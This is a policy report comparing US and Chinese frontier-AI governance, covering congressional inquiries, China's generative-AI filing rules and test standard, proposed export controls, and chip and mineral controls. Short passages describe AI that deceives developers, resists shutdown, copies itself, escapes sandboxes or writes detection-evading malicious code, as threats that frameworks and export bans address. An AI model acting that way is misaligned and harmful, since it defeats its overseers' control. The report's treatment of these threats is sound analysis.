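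Investigations should be easier than legislation, because they don't need 60 votes in the Senate or the president's signature. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats plan to examine AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents, federal agencies' use of AI for surveillance, and the administration's decisions on chip exports. Hawley, a Republican, had already opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack in September. A House committee could also demand the secret framework under which the government reviews new models. The administration might withhold it as classified or privileged, but companies can't claim that privilege to withhold what officials told them.

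Hearings can reveal how the executive branch is using its powers and give legislators evidence for a later law. They do not stop a company from training or releasing a model, but they can change its behaviour, since its executives may fix a problem rather than explain it under oath.

### Is a statute worth the wait?

When Obernolte and Trahan published their draft in June, they argued that Trump's executive order was not enough and that lasting rules would require Congress, Mondaq reported. Biden's reporting requirement ended quickly, which supports their argument. But a statute does not guarantee that officials will use the powers it creates. Under the FRONTIER Act, only the commerce secretary could suspend a model, and a president who considered the danger a hoax could choose a secretary who would never do so. Even then, state attorneys general could sue for fines under many of the bill's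 other provisions. Congress can also make a law's provisions temporary. Under the June draft, the audits, CAISI's legal status and the limits on state law would all expire after three years.

In a September interview quoted in Common Dreams' *We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike*, Johnson said Congress was "obviously less qualified" to write AI rules than the people building the technology. Developers know more about their models, but they profit from releasing them, and legislators regulate aircraft and medicines without designing either. The pace of AI is a better reason to doubt Congress's ability to write the rules. If the FRONTIER Act became law in January 2027 and officials used all the time it allows, the largest developers would not have to hire a licensed assessor until mid-2028 or later. The Commerce Department could raise the Act's compute threshold but not lower it, so if developers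 learned to build dangerous models with less computing power, only Congress could bring those models under the law.

A well-designed statute can avoid much of this delay. Congress can set the general duty and leave the technical details to an agency, which can update them more often. The FRONTIER Act would require yearly reviews of the rules for safety plans, and an emergency order would take effect as soon as officials delivered it. This flexibility gives officials some of the discretion that critics objected to in June, so the requirements for written reasons, expiry dates and reports to Congress are very important. Most of the delay so far has come from Congress's failure to pass a first law.

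Congress can move fast after a shock. In 2008 it approved a $700 billion financial rescue within two weeks of the Treasury's request. Senator Brian Schatz, who co-sponsored Warner's bill, said in September that the Senate should return to Washington if AI caused a catastrophe before the election. Legislating after a catastrophe may work for a large cyberattack, but it fails for loss of control or an engineered pandemic if the damage is irreversible by the time members vote. Congress therefore has the strongest reason to act early on the power to halt a dangerous model, which it could enact while members still disagree about audits and state law.

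## What can the Chinese party-state do about frontier AI?

The Chinese party-state can keep an AI service off its domestic market until officials accept it, and can order it shut down afterwards. No US statute gives Washington a similar general power. China's release rules have applied since August 2023, but they mostly concern whether a model produces forbidden content. Its policy on loss of control is largely guidance. In October 2026 two ministries proposed export licences for advanced models, and the proposal was still a draft in early December.

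### Who sets the line and who writes the rules

The Politburo and its Standing Committee set overall policy, and Xi Jinping leads both. At a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025, Xi called for self-reliance in chips and software, and for systems to monitor AI risks, give early warning and respond to emergencies. Officials treat such a speech as an instruction because the Party decides their promotions, even though it contains no thresholds or penalties and doesn't directly bind companies.

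Party commissions coordinate the work below that level. Xi chairs the cyberspace commission, whose staff office is also the state's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The same officials therefore answer to the Party and write rules for companies. The State Council issues national programmes and supervises the ministries.

The CAC has the main role in approving AI services for the public. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology promotes the industry and shapes its technical standards, while the science ministry funds research and oversees research ethics. The commerce and science ministries jointly control technology exports. The Ministry of State Security handles espionage and can investigate leaks of technology, but it publishes few rules for AI developers. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, also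 leads security reviews of foreign investment.

Several of these bodies can act on the same company. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. According to ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, the commerce ministry reviewed the deal, and the NDRC then led a security review that forced the companies to reverse it, even though Manus had already moved to Singapore.

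Ministries with different aims also bargain over the rules. The CAC's April 2023 draft on generative AI would have required all generated content to be true and accurate, which no developer could guarantee. In the final version, issued that July, the CAC and six other agencies instead asked providers to take effective measures to improve accuracy, and they exempted research and internal use.

China has no general AI statute comparable to the bills before the US Congress. The State Council listed an AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then replaced it in 2025 with a vaguer promise to work on legislation for AI's healthy development. Ministries therefore set most of the detailed duties and can revise them without a vote in the legislature.

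### What a developer must do before release

The main release rules are the 2023 *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*. They cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, as the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) explains in *外资企业大模型落地中国* ("Bringing foreign companies' large models to China"). They normally don't cover a tool that only a company's own employees use. Lawyers disagree about whether they cover services for business customers. Some argue that a closed group of named clients is not "the public", while others would include any standard product that a developer sells to businesses in general.

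If the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the developer must carry out a security assessment or hire someone to do it. The benchmark is a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, so it is not law in itself, but regulators use it to judge applications.

The assessment begins with the training data. The developer should reject any source in which more than 5% of the material is illegal or harmful. Staff then check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items by hand, and at least 96% must be acceptable. Software checks at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% of what it checks must be acceptable.

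Next come tests of the finished model:

- **Acceptable answers.** The developer writes at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk and puts at least 1,000 of them to the model. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
- **Required refusals.** The developer writes at least 500 questions that the model should decline and tries at least 300. The model must refuse at least 95%.
- **Unnecessary refusals.** Another 500 or more questions cover subjects such as China's political system and history that the model should be willing to discuss. It may refuse no more than 5% of a sample of at least 300.

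A model tested on the minimum sample sizes could pass despite giving 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and answering 15 of the 300 questions it should refuse. That may be a workable standard for insults or banned political slogans, but it would be far too lenient for instructions on making a biological weapon, where one good answer could be enough. The 31 risks include content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of personal rights. None of them covers a model that deceives its developer or resists being switched off.

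The developer then files the results with the provincial branch of the CAC, which examines the application and can test the model before passing it to the national office. Although the process is called filing, it works much like a licence because a company cannot safely launch until the regulator accepts the application. The CAC reported that 346 services had completed the process by the end of March 2025.

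An application built on an already filed model can use a simpler local registration. Jincheng Tongda & Neal give the example of Mercedes-Benz, whose Chinese sales company completed procedures in November 2025 for an assistant that uses a ByteDance model. Siemens filed its own model a month later. Applications built on a filed model must show users the model's name and its filing or registration number. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content, partly under a mandatory national standard.

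### Penalties and incident reports

A provider that discovers illegal output must stop it, correct the model and report the matter. Under the 2023 measures, officials can issue warnings and order corrections, and they can suspend the service if the provider refuses to comply or the breach is serious. They can also impose heavier penalties under other laws, such as the amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, which allows fines of up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for the most serious breaches. That is small for a company like Alibaba or ByteDance, so the threat of suspension probably matters more. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the CAC can have it blocked inside China.

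China's separate rules on cybersecurity incidents have applied since November 2025. Most network operators must report a serious incident within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure within one hour, whereas California usually allows 15 days. The Chinese deadlines would probably apply if an AI agent broke into another company's systems and did enough damage. They would not apply if a model only deceived its developers in a laboratory, although the FRONTIER Act's sponsors in Congress want companies to disclose early warnings of that kind.

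These rules give the CAC considerable power over which AI systems the Chinese public can use. They do not require permission to train a model, however large, and they do not cover systems that a developer runs only for its own staff, so they do little to reduce the risk of losing control of a model before its release.

### How officials treat loss of control

Chinese officials have discussed that danger openly since at least September 2024, when the country's cybersecurity standards committee published the first *AI Safety Governance Framework*. The committee wrote that future AI might acquire resources on its own, copy itself and try to take control from humans. In the second version, from September 2025, the committee made preventing loss of control one of its principles and proposed grading risks by severity. A third version followed in September 2026.

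The frameworks show which risks officials take seriously and often foreshadow later standards. But they are guidance, so a developer that ignores one commits no offence unless its conduct also breaks a law or regulation.

In May 2026 the government issued a policy on AI agents, which make human control a more practical problem because they can use software and operate other systems. Officials also plan a mandatory standard for agent safety. Under Chinese law a mandatory standard binds companies, while a policy document mainly directs officials. Until the standard takes effect, Chinese developers face no binding technical test specifically for whether people can keep control of an agent.

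The Cybersecurity Law now also directs the state to strengthen the monitoring, assessment and supervision of AI risks. This provision is binding but general. It does not specify which capabilities are too dangerous or when a company must stop a training run.

Xi has tied AI policy to openness as well as safety. In his opening speech at the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai, he called for open source, collaboration and sharing, and described AI as a new engine of world growth. In October the commerce ministry said one reason for new export rules was to keep AI under human control, but it also promised to make open-source releases easy. Openness and safety conflict when a very capable model has open weights.

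### The export controls proposed in October 2026

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of banned and restricted technology exports. Of these, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and five biomedicine. The ministries would ban exports of 14 and require a licence for the other 26. Six of the bans and 17 of the licence requirements are in AI, by Jincheng Tongda & Neal's count in *技术出口目录修订* (2026) ("Revision of the technology export catalogue").

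China has used the catalogue since 2001. *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, includes the battery technologies that the ministries added in July 2025. In 2020, while the first Trump administration was trying to force a sale of TikTok, the ministries added two AI entries, covering personalised recommendation and AI interface technology. The new proposal would extend the catalogue to frontier models.

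The proposed AI export bans cover some of the most dangerous uses in cyberspace. One would apply to AI that generates malicious code and changes the code to avoid detection, if the AI meets set performance levels and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, says the listed abilities also include self-replication and escaping from a sandbox, an isolated environment for testing software. The ministries would also ban exports of high-performance agents for highly sensitive settings, certain systems for detecting manipulated content, and models trained on what the government classes as "core data".

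Exporters would need a licence for AI that helps find software flaws, advanced agent technology, some chip designs, and software that coordinates clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) also lists voice recognition and translation between Chinese and minority languages, which have little to do with frontier risk. In ChinaTalk's view, the controls on these language technologies mainly serve state security, while those on frontier models and chips mainly protect intellectual property.

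The commerce ministry gave safety as its first reason for the AI controls. In its published answers to reporters (2026), it said criminals or other non-state groups could use the technology against critical infrastructure, and that controls would help ensure AI "always remains under human control". An export ban can keep the technology from foreign buyers, but it does not stop a Chinese company from building it or losing control of it at home.

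The ministries took comments until 15 November. The South Korean law firm Yulchon wrote in *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026) that the ministries would settle the final scope after the comment period. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated 3 December, still describes the changes as a proposal, so the new bans and licence requirements were not yet in force at that date.

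The ministries' one immediate requirement is registration. Since 16 October, companies have had to register with the commerce ministry before exporting any of the 40 technologies, including exports already under way. This covers transferring ownership abroad, licensing the technology to a foreign user, letting a foreign party take control of it, and any other cases the ministry adds. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with such a requirement, and thinks officials want better data before they decide what to license.

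Registration gives the state notice of a deal before the technology leaves China, though it is not a licence. It would have covered the sale of Manus, for instance, if the company's technology met one of the listed tests. The commerce ministry also has a stronger power under the revised Foreign Trade Law, in force since March 2026. With the State Council's approval, it can temporarily ban or restrict an export that is not in the catalogue, as Mondaq's *AI出海与出口管制* (2026) ("Taking AI abroad and export controls") explains. Beijing could use that power to stop the export of a model before the new catalogue is final.

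### Which models would need a licence?

English-language accounts disagree about how the criteria for a frontier model combine. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reported that the controls would apply to models trained on "important data" *and* containing at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranking in the world's top ten. On that reading, size alone might not bring a model under the controls if it was trained on ordinary data.

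The draft's Chinese text separates the two. One entry covers models trained on important data, which means data whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. Another covers the core technology of large models, and any one of three tests is enough:

- The developer used at least 10^26 FLOP.
- The model has at least 2 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up its weights.
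- The model's abilities have reached a "global leading level" (能力达到全球领先水平), which a note in the draft defines as a global top-ten place.

Jincheng Tongda & Neal describe the size test and the "important data" test as alternative conditions. ChinaTalk, which also worked from the Chinese draft, reads them the same way, as do Akin and Colville. The controls therefore apply if either test is met.

The data entry has two exceptions. It would not cover a model if anyone could lawfully obtain the important data from public sources. It would also not cover a model if the important data made up no more than 0.1% of the training data, did not substantially improve research ability in the field concerned, and did not reappear in the model's answers, provided the developer took the necessary safety measures. Jincheng Tongda & Neal point out that these exceptions do not protect a model that meets one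 of the three tests for core technology.

The size and compute tests can give very different results. Engineers estimate training compute as 6 × parameters × tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to improve that prediction.

A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. If it has 2 trillion parameters, it reaches the threshold of 10^26 FLOP after training on about 8.3 trillion tokens, since 6 × (2 × 10^12) × (8.3 × 10^12) ≈ 10^26. A sparse model, also called a mixture of experts, uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token. If it uses 50 billion of its 2 trillion parameters, it reaches the same threshold after about 333 trillion tokens, or 40 times as many.

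Chinese developers often build sparse models because they have less compute. One of the largest is Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, whose name indicates 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active at a time. Alibaba trained its earlier Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. If it used the same number for this model, training would have taken about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of the compute threshold, although the model easily meets the size test.

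ChinaTalk, citing Epoch AI, puts the largest Chinese training runs at roughly that level and says that no released Chinese model had reached 10^26 FLOP by 20 October. The training run for xAI's Grok 4 was about 25 times larger than the largest Chinese runs. Four Chinese models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, exceeded 2 trillion parameters, but a Chinese rule with only the American compute threshold would have missed all four.

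A developer could avoid the size test by stopping just short of 2 trillion parameters, but its model might still qualify through the rankings. These cover overall performance, specialised abilities, worldwide use, safety, training efficiency and possibly other qualities. A cheap model that many people use could therefore need a licence even if much stronger models exist. Colville mentions DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which was then the most-used model on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. The draft doesn't name the organisations whose rankings count.

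The ranking test would keep up with progress better than a fixed number, but it would be hard to apply. A company might need a licence one month and not the next because a competitor released a better model. Officials would also have wide discretion over which ranking to use.

### Would the controls stop open-weight releases?

The draft would not restrict technology that a company has already released openly or described in academic papers, so people abroad could keep using the published weights of Kimi K3. Moonshot might still need a licence to transfer parts it had kept private, such as unpublished code or intermediate versions of the weights.

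For models in the licensed category, treatment would depend mainly on what leaves China:

| How a company offers the model abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Foreign users send requests through an app, a website or a programming interface | Outside the controls |
| A lightweight version runs on the user's device | Outside the controls |
| The company runs the model in its own cloud abroad | An export, but an automatic licence may be available |
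| A foreign customer receives the weights and runs the model | An export that needs a licence |
| The company publishes the weights for the first time | An export, but an automatic licence may be available |

China's commerce ministry thus took almost the opposite approach to Lutnick, who in June restricted foreigners' access to models that stayed on Anthropic's servers. The ministry would let foreigners use models through a server and focus on controlling the transfer of weights and other core technology. This fits the ordinary idea of an export better, but it would do less to stop a foreign criminal from misusing a model over the internet. The provider could still watch for abuse and close the account.

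How much control the state gains over new open-weight models depends on the automatic licences. The ministry said that companies could basically export as soon as they had reported. China has used automatic licences for goods since 2004, and they usually take about ten working days, but Colville found no established procedure for technology. He expects officials to monitor open releases rather than obstruct them, but warns that the ministries could later use the licensing procedure to delay or block one.

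The boundary of "core technology" is uncertain even for software that is not a model. Four days after the ministries published the draft, DeepSeek released DeepInfer, a system that helps models run faster and more cheaply. Colville thinks DeepInfer might count as core technology, because the draft includes methods for speeding up models and DeepInfer supports a model that led the OpenRouter list. ChinaTalk noted that the draft also gives developers a reason to publish large models before the rules become final.

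Beijing had been moving towards closer control of the strongest open-weight models for some months. In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) described an emerging system in which developers could release basic models freely, frontier models would go through a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay in China. The October draft resembles this plan, but an automatic licence would be a much weaker safeguard than a security review.

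China also has economic reasons to keep model weights open. Cheung and Wang argue that openness helps compensate for a shortage of compute. Leading Chinese AI founders think this shortage has left the country about two years behind the United States. Chinese chipmakers can also adapt their hardware to a widely available model. Blocking many releases would damage a strategy that has attracted users around the world to Chinese developers' models.

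### Does China already regulate what America only debates?

The Chinese party-state can mostly control the public release of AI services. A Chinese chatbot developer has to test its service and satisfy a regulator before launch, while US federal testing remains formally voluntary. Chinese labelling rules and deadlines for reporting incidents are also in force. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has examined AI services for several years, and it could add tests for biological weapons capabilities or dangerous cyber capabilities without creating a new institution.

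China compares much less favourably on the catastrophic risks that American bills address. Its release rules contain no equivalent of the FRONTIER Act's outside audits, reports of deception by models or emergency suspensions. The party-state could probably stop a project by other means, and a Chinese company ordered to stop would have little chance of challenging the order in an independent court.

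The content tests support critics' view that China's rules mainly protect political control. The standard lists violations of core socialist values first among its 31 risks, and its pass marks for what a chatbot may say about politics are more precise than any China has set for whether people can shut down an agent. But political control is not the only aim. The proposed ban on exporting AI that can attack infrastructure or copy itself addresses dangers that also worry American officials, and the planned agent standard could give developers binding duties on loss of control.

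Growth targets are the other constraint. In August 2025 the State Council published its "AI Plus" plan to spread AI through research, industry, consumer services, public administration and other fields. It aims for adoption of new smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The plan mentions safety, but ministries and local governments can compete to meet the adoption targets, and there is no comparable national target for safety measures, such as the share of agents that have passed a shutdown test.

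Officials have already accommodated growth in several rules. They softened the 2023 draft on generative AI, and in October the commerce ministry stressed that it had consulted major companies and that most AI technology would remain free to export. These choices don't prove that officials always put growth ahead of safety. A simpler filing procedure for small applications is reasonable, because requiring every one to go through the full process would burden companies without doing much about catastrophic risk.

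A harder case would be a leading Chinese model that failed a serious safety test just as an American competitor moved ahead. Current rules would let the developer keep using the model internally while it worked on the problem. Stopping that use would require a decision from officials who are also responsible for helping China catch up. The Politburo could quickly settle a dispute among them, but no published rule requires it to choose safety.

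## Do controls on chips and minerals lower the risk?

Chinese developers are short of compute partly because the United States has restricted their access to advanced AI chips since 2022. Beijing has responded by restricting exports of minerals that American industry needs. Supporters of the chip controls argue that an American lead in AI leaves time for safety work and gives Washington something to bargain with. The controls have probably slowed Chinese developers, though nobody has a good measure of how much. But the Trump administration has shown little interest in using the lead to slow development at home.

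### Why governments can control chips

Only a few companies can make advanced AI chips, whereas anyone can copy a file. Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI compute, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). To print the finest circuits, TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. The chips are also physical goods that pass through ports and end up in large buildings.

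The foreign direct product rule lets Washington regulate factories in Taiwan. US export law ordinarily covers goods that are in the United States, come from there or contain enough American parts. The rule adds goods made entirely abroad if the maker used certain US technology, software or equipment and the goods are going to a restricted country or customer. If a Chinese company designs an AI chip and orders it from TSMC, no American company is a party to the deal. But TSMC uses American machines and design software, so TSMC needs a US licence if the chip is powerful enough to fall under the controls. A foreign manufacturer that ignores the rule risks fines and the loss of the American technology it depends on.

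The Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS, widened the rule again in December 2024 with *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*. In May 2025, BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world "risks violating" US regulations, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. Huawei is China's largest designer of AI chips, and its suppliers may have used American technology without a licence.

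Officials have much less control over a chip after it is sold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that the controls rely on officials being able to check who uses a chip, notice when a buyer resells it through a third country, and stop restricted companies from renting the same computing power online. The controls do not give officials any of these abilities. Most disputes since 2022 have been about one of these gaps.

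### From the first ban to the H200

BIS issued the first broad controls on 7 October 2022, requiring licences for chips that exceeded set limits on both processing power and the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia then made the H800 for the Chinese market, slowing its connection to other chips to stay within the limits. DeepSeek used H800s for its V3 and R1 models, as *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) reports.

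A year later BIS dropped the connection test and began to measure performance density, or processing power relative to chip size. It also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries to stop resale through third parties, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration never enforced, would have required chip licences worldwide.

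In December 2025 Trump relaxed the controls by agreeing to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with a 25% fee for the US government. The H200 is one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which remained off limits. Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had been planning tighter controls and thought Trump agreed with them. According to officials quoted in Mint's *The Nvidia scandal is emboldening China hawks*, the policy changed after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called Trump. In January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped presuming it would deny licences for these sales and began reviewing each case.

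Companies asked to ship 3.4 million chips to China over the following months, and BIS approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The approvals covered the H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X. They included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. These four companies account for 31% of the approved chips, and all four are now on the Pentagon's list of companies it links to the Chinese military.

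None of the chips had reached China by May. In July BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few (Outlook India, *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*, 2026). Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping H200s to China. Chinese policy may also have held back sales, because regulators told new data-centre projects with state funding to use only domestic AI chips (Heffernan, *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*, 2026).

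The licences came with conditions on security and volume. Nvidia's top lawyer told a House committee that two of the buyers, Alibaba and ByteDance, had suggested changes to the proposed terms, which he then explained to US agencies on a call. Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026) reports that it is unclear whether the Commerce Department accepted any of the changes. The department said it routinely discusses conditions with licence applicants. Reuters also found that a blacklisted Chinese university with close military ties had bought H200 chips in October.

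### Smuggling and the Megaspeed case

Chinese buyers have obtained far more restricted chips through smuggling than through the H200 licences. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents (the processing power of one Nvidia H100, a 2022 chip) by the end of 2025. The report's middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the compute in China at that time. Some of the chips may have come through Malaysia, since China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25 while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of these exports.

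The best-known suspect is Megaspeed, a Singaporean data-centre company that bought billions of dollars of Nvidia chips. US authorities began investigating it in 2024 on suspicion of smuggling, which the company denies. According to a New York Times account that Lau and colleagues summarise, Commerce Department agents worked on the case for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the Justice Department took it over in late 2025. Kessler had allowed Nvidia's top lawyer to speak to the investigators. Nvidia decided in October 2025 to block sales to Megaspeed, but the lawyer said he may not have told customers in Southeast Asia about the block, so they could have kept supplying it.

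The Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, on 23 November 2026. By then the case had given both parties in Congress a reason to question how the administration had handled chip exports. US intelligence officials had concluded that a former Megaspeed executive close to Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset, which China denies. Huang resigned, and Trump pressed Nvidia's board to take him back, which it did after 11 days.

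### The rule on overseas data centres

A Chinese developer doesn't have to smuggle chips if it can rent them in Malaysia. BIS released a rule against such rentals on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. In a passage quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), BIS acknowledged that the "Department of Treasury and the National Security Council" had directed the writing of the rule. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had been more sympathetic to selling chips.

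Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide a large amount of computing power to a company with headquarters or a parent in China or another restricted country. The threshold for a large amount is the maximum computing power of about 750 H100 or H200 chips. If each chip did 10^15 operations a second without pause, 750 of them would take about ten months to do 2 × 10^25 operations, roughly the size of the largest Chinese training runs. The threshold is therefore low enough to affect serious training but still lets small customers rent computing power.

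A developer can't avoid the requirement by splitting one job between sites, because BIS counts data centres that share workloads as one. The developer could still rent smaller amounts of computing power from several unconnected centres for separate tasks, such as answering users' questions.

The requirement also applies to chips already abroad if a data centre starts using them for a restricted customer. Existing operations have 90 days to get a licence. BIS will judge applications case by case, as Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains, so the effect will depend on how many it refuses. Suppliers must keep records of how a data centre checks its customers' ownership, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

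BIS also began requiring licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for some American companies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the rule tightened the limits on factories making chips for designers without US approval and formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model weights. South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers suspended some shipments to Chinese customers after the new restrictions came out, according to BOL News' *China extends key mineral export relief in U.S. trade dispute*.

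### What the 2027 defence bill is due to contain

As of 5 December 2026 the NDAA for fiscal year 2027 was not yet law, and its final text was still unpublished. House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach three chip measures, and the last committee chairman whose consent they needed gave it on 3 December, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. She describes the measures as follows:

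- **AI OVERWATCH Act.** Chipmakers could not sell Blackwell-level chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. The act would also restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips abroad.
- **Chip Security Act.** The Commerce Department would have to require a location tracker or inventory check for advanced AI chips sent abroad.
- **MATCH Act.** Officials would negotiate with allies on tighter limits for chipmaking equipment, then apply US controls to foreign companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron. These companies would need US permission to service restricted machines in China. An earlier version would have banned the servicing.

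Congress has softened its demands in some places. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act by 42 votes to 2 in January. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) explains that this version gave Congress 30 days to block individual licences by passing a joint resolution. A president could have vetoed such a resolution. Lau and colleagues describe a later version with a permanent ban. The 18-month minimum is shorter, but it would bind the president without another vote.

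The ban would mostly put Trump's stated policy into law, because he already says China should not have Blackwell chips. As Eastland describes it, the ban would not cover the H200, so the Commerce Department could continue to license that chip. Its main effect would be to stop Trump from offering Blackwells to Xi in a trade deal while it lasted. This would protect the controls from another sudden reversal but give Washington less to offer in negotiations.

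The tracking requirement could do more for enforcement. Nvidia and an industry group had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible, but at the end of November Nvidia said it would require specialised cloud companies outside the United States to install software that can report where Nvidia's processors are. Tracking can reveal that a server has moved to China, but not what a customer in Singapore is training.

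Both chambers must still pass the bill. The White House has indicated it will support some of the chip measures, and European leaders want it to drop the limits on Dutch equipment. China also objected when the measures entered the defence bill in July, calling them a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

### China's control of minerals

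China has a similar advantage at the other end of the supply chain. It produces 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in chips and radar, according to US Geological Survey estimates in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). It also refines 91% of rare earths, a group of 17 metals, and makes 94% of the magnets that contain them, according to Freedom Bunker's *Beijing Halts Critical Minerals Ban To Avoid US Escalation* (2026). These magnets go into products such as motors and missiles. Other countries have deposits, but it takes years to build refineries and train people to run them.

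In December 2024 China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in retaliation for wider chip controls. During the 2025 trade war it began to restrict rare earths, and manufacturers abroad ran short of magnets. The United States made several concessions. According to SemiAnalysis, Lutnick said the United States had to resume some Nvidia sales to get China to resume shipments of key materials.

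Beijing announced much broader rare-earth controls in October 2025. They would have covered some goods made abroad with Chinese materials or technology, much as the foreign direct product rule covers chips made abroad with American technology. The announcement followed the new US Affiliates Rule, which automatically extended the Entity List to any company at least 50% owned by listed companies. China suspended its controls and the US suspended its rule after Trump and Xi agreed to a truce in South Korea.

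| Measure | Imposed by | Status under the truce |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States | China, December 2024 | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Ban on exports of dual-use goods to US military users | China, December 2024 | Still in force |
| Additional rare-earth controls | China, October 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Affiliates Rule | United States, September 2025 | Suspended in November 2025 for one year |

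China's suspension of its export controls on strategic metals never lifted the military ban, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). Swanson's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (2025) gives 10 November 2026 as the end of the US pause. During that pause, a Chinese subsidiary that was not itself blacklisted could buy controlled goods on easier terms than its blacklisted parent. A New York Times investigation found that some companies approved to handle H200 chips were tied to blacklisted ones.

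China's commerce ministry said the November rule on data centres violated understandings between Trump and Xi, and it threatened countermeasures. But eight days after BIS released the rule, the ministry extended the suspension of the minerals ban. Beijing evidently wanted to keep the truce, at least until the two leaders met again in Miami in mid-December. It also kept the suspensions short, so it can restore the controls within weeks if Congress or the Commerce Department goes further.

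Beijing can restrict mineral exports to retaliate against chip controls, but doing so doesn't supply the computing power it lacks. The restrictions are also likely to become less effective as other countries build refineries. Trump said in November that the United States would catch up within ten months, which Freedom Bunker considered too optimistic.

### How far ahead is the United States?

Epoch AI estimates from customs records that about 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China made itself. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that wants stricter controls, counts the compute that Chinese companies can use, wherever it is. According to the Russian technology site ServerNews, the institute estimates a total of 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026, about 1 million of them rented abroad, and forecasts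 8.8 million in 2027.

These counts have wide margins of error because smugglers don't disclose their sales. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also explains that an H100-equivalent measures only a chip's peak speed, so a cluster with too little memory or slow connections may do much less useful work than another with the same total.

*United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports an Institute for Progress estimate that Chinese models trail American ones by about 6.5 months. The institute's analysts calculate that the American advantage in training compute, roughly 16 to 1, would by itself produce a lead of about 13 months, and they think Chinese developers recover about half of that by distilling American models. Some Chinese AI founders put the gap at about two years, so the estimate depends heavily on who is measuring and what they count.

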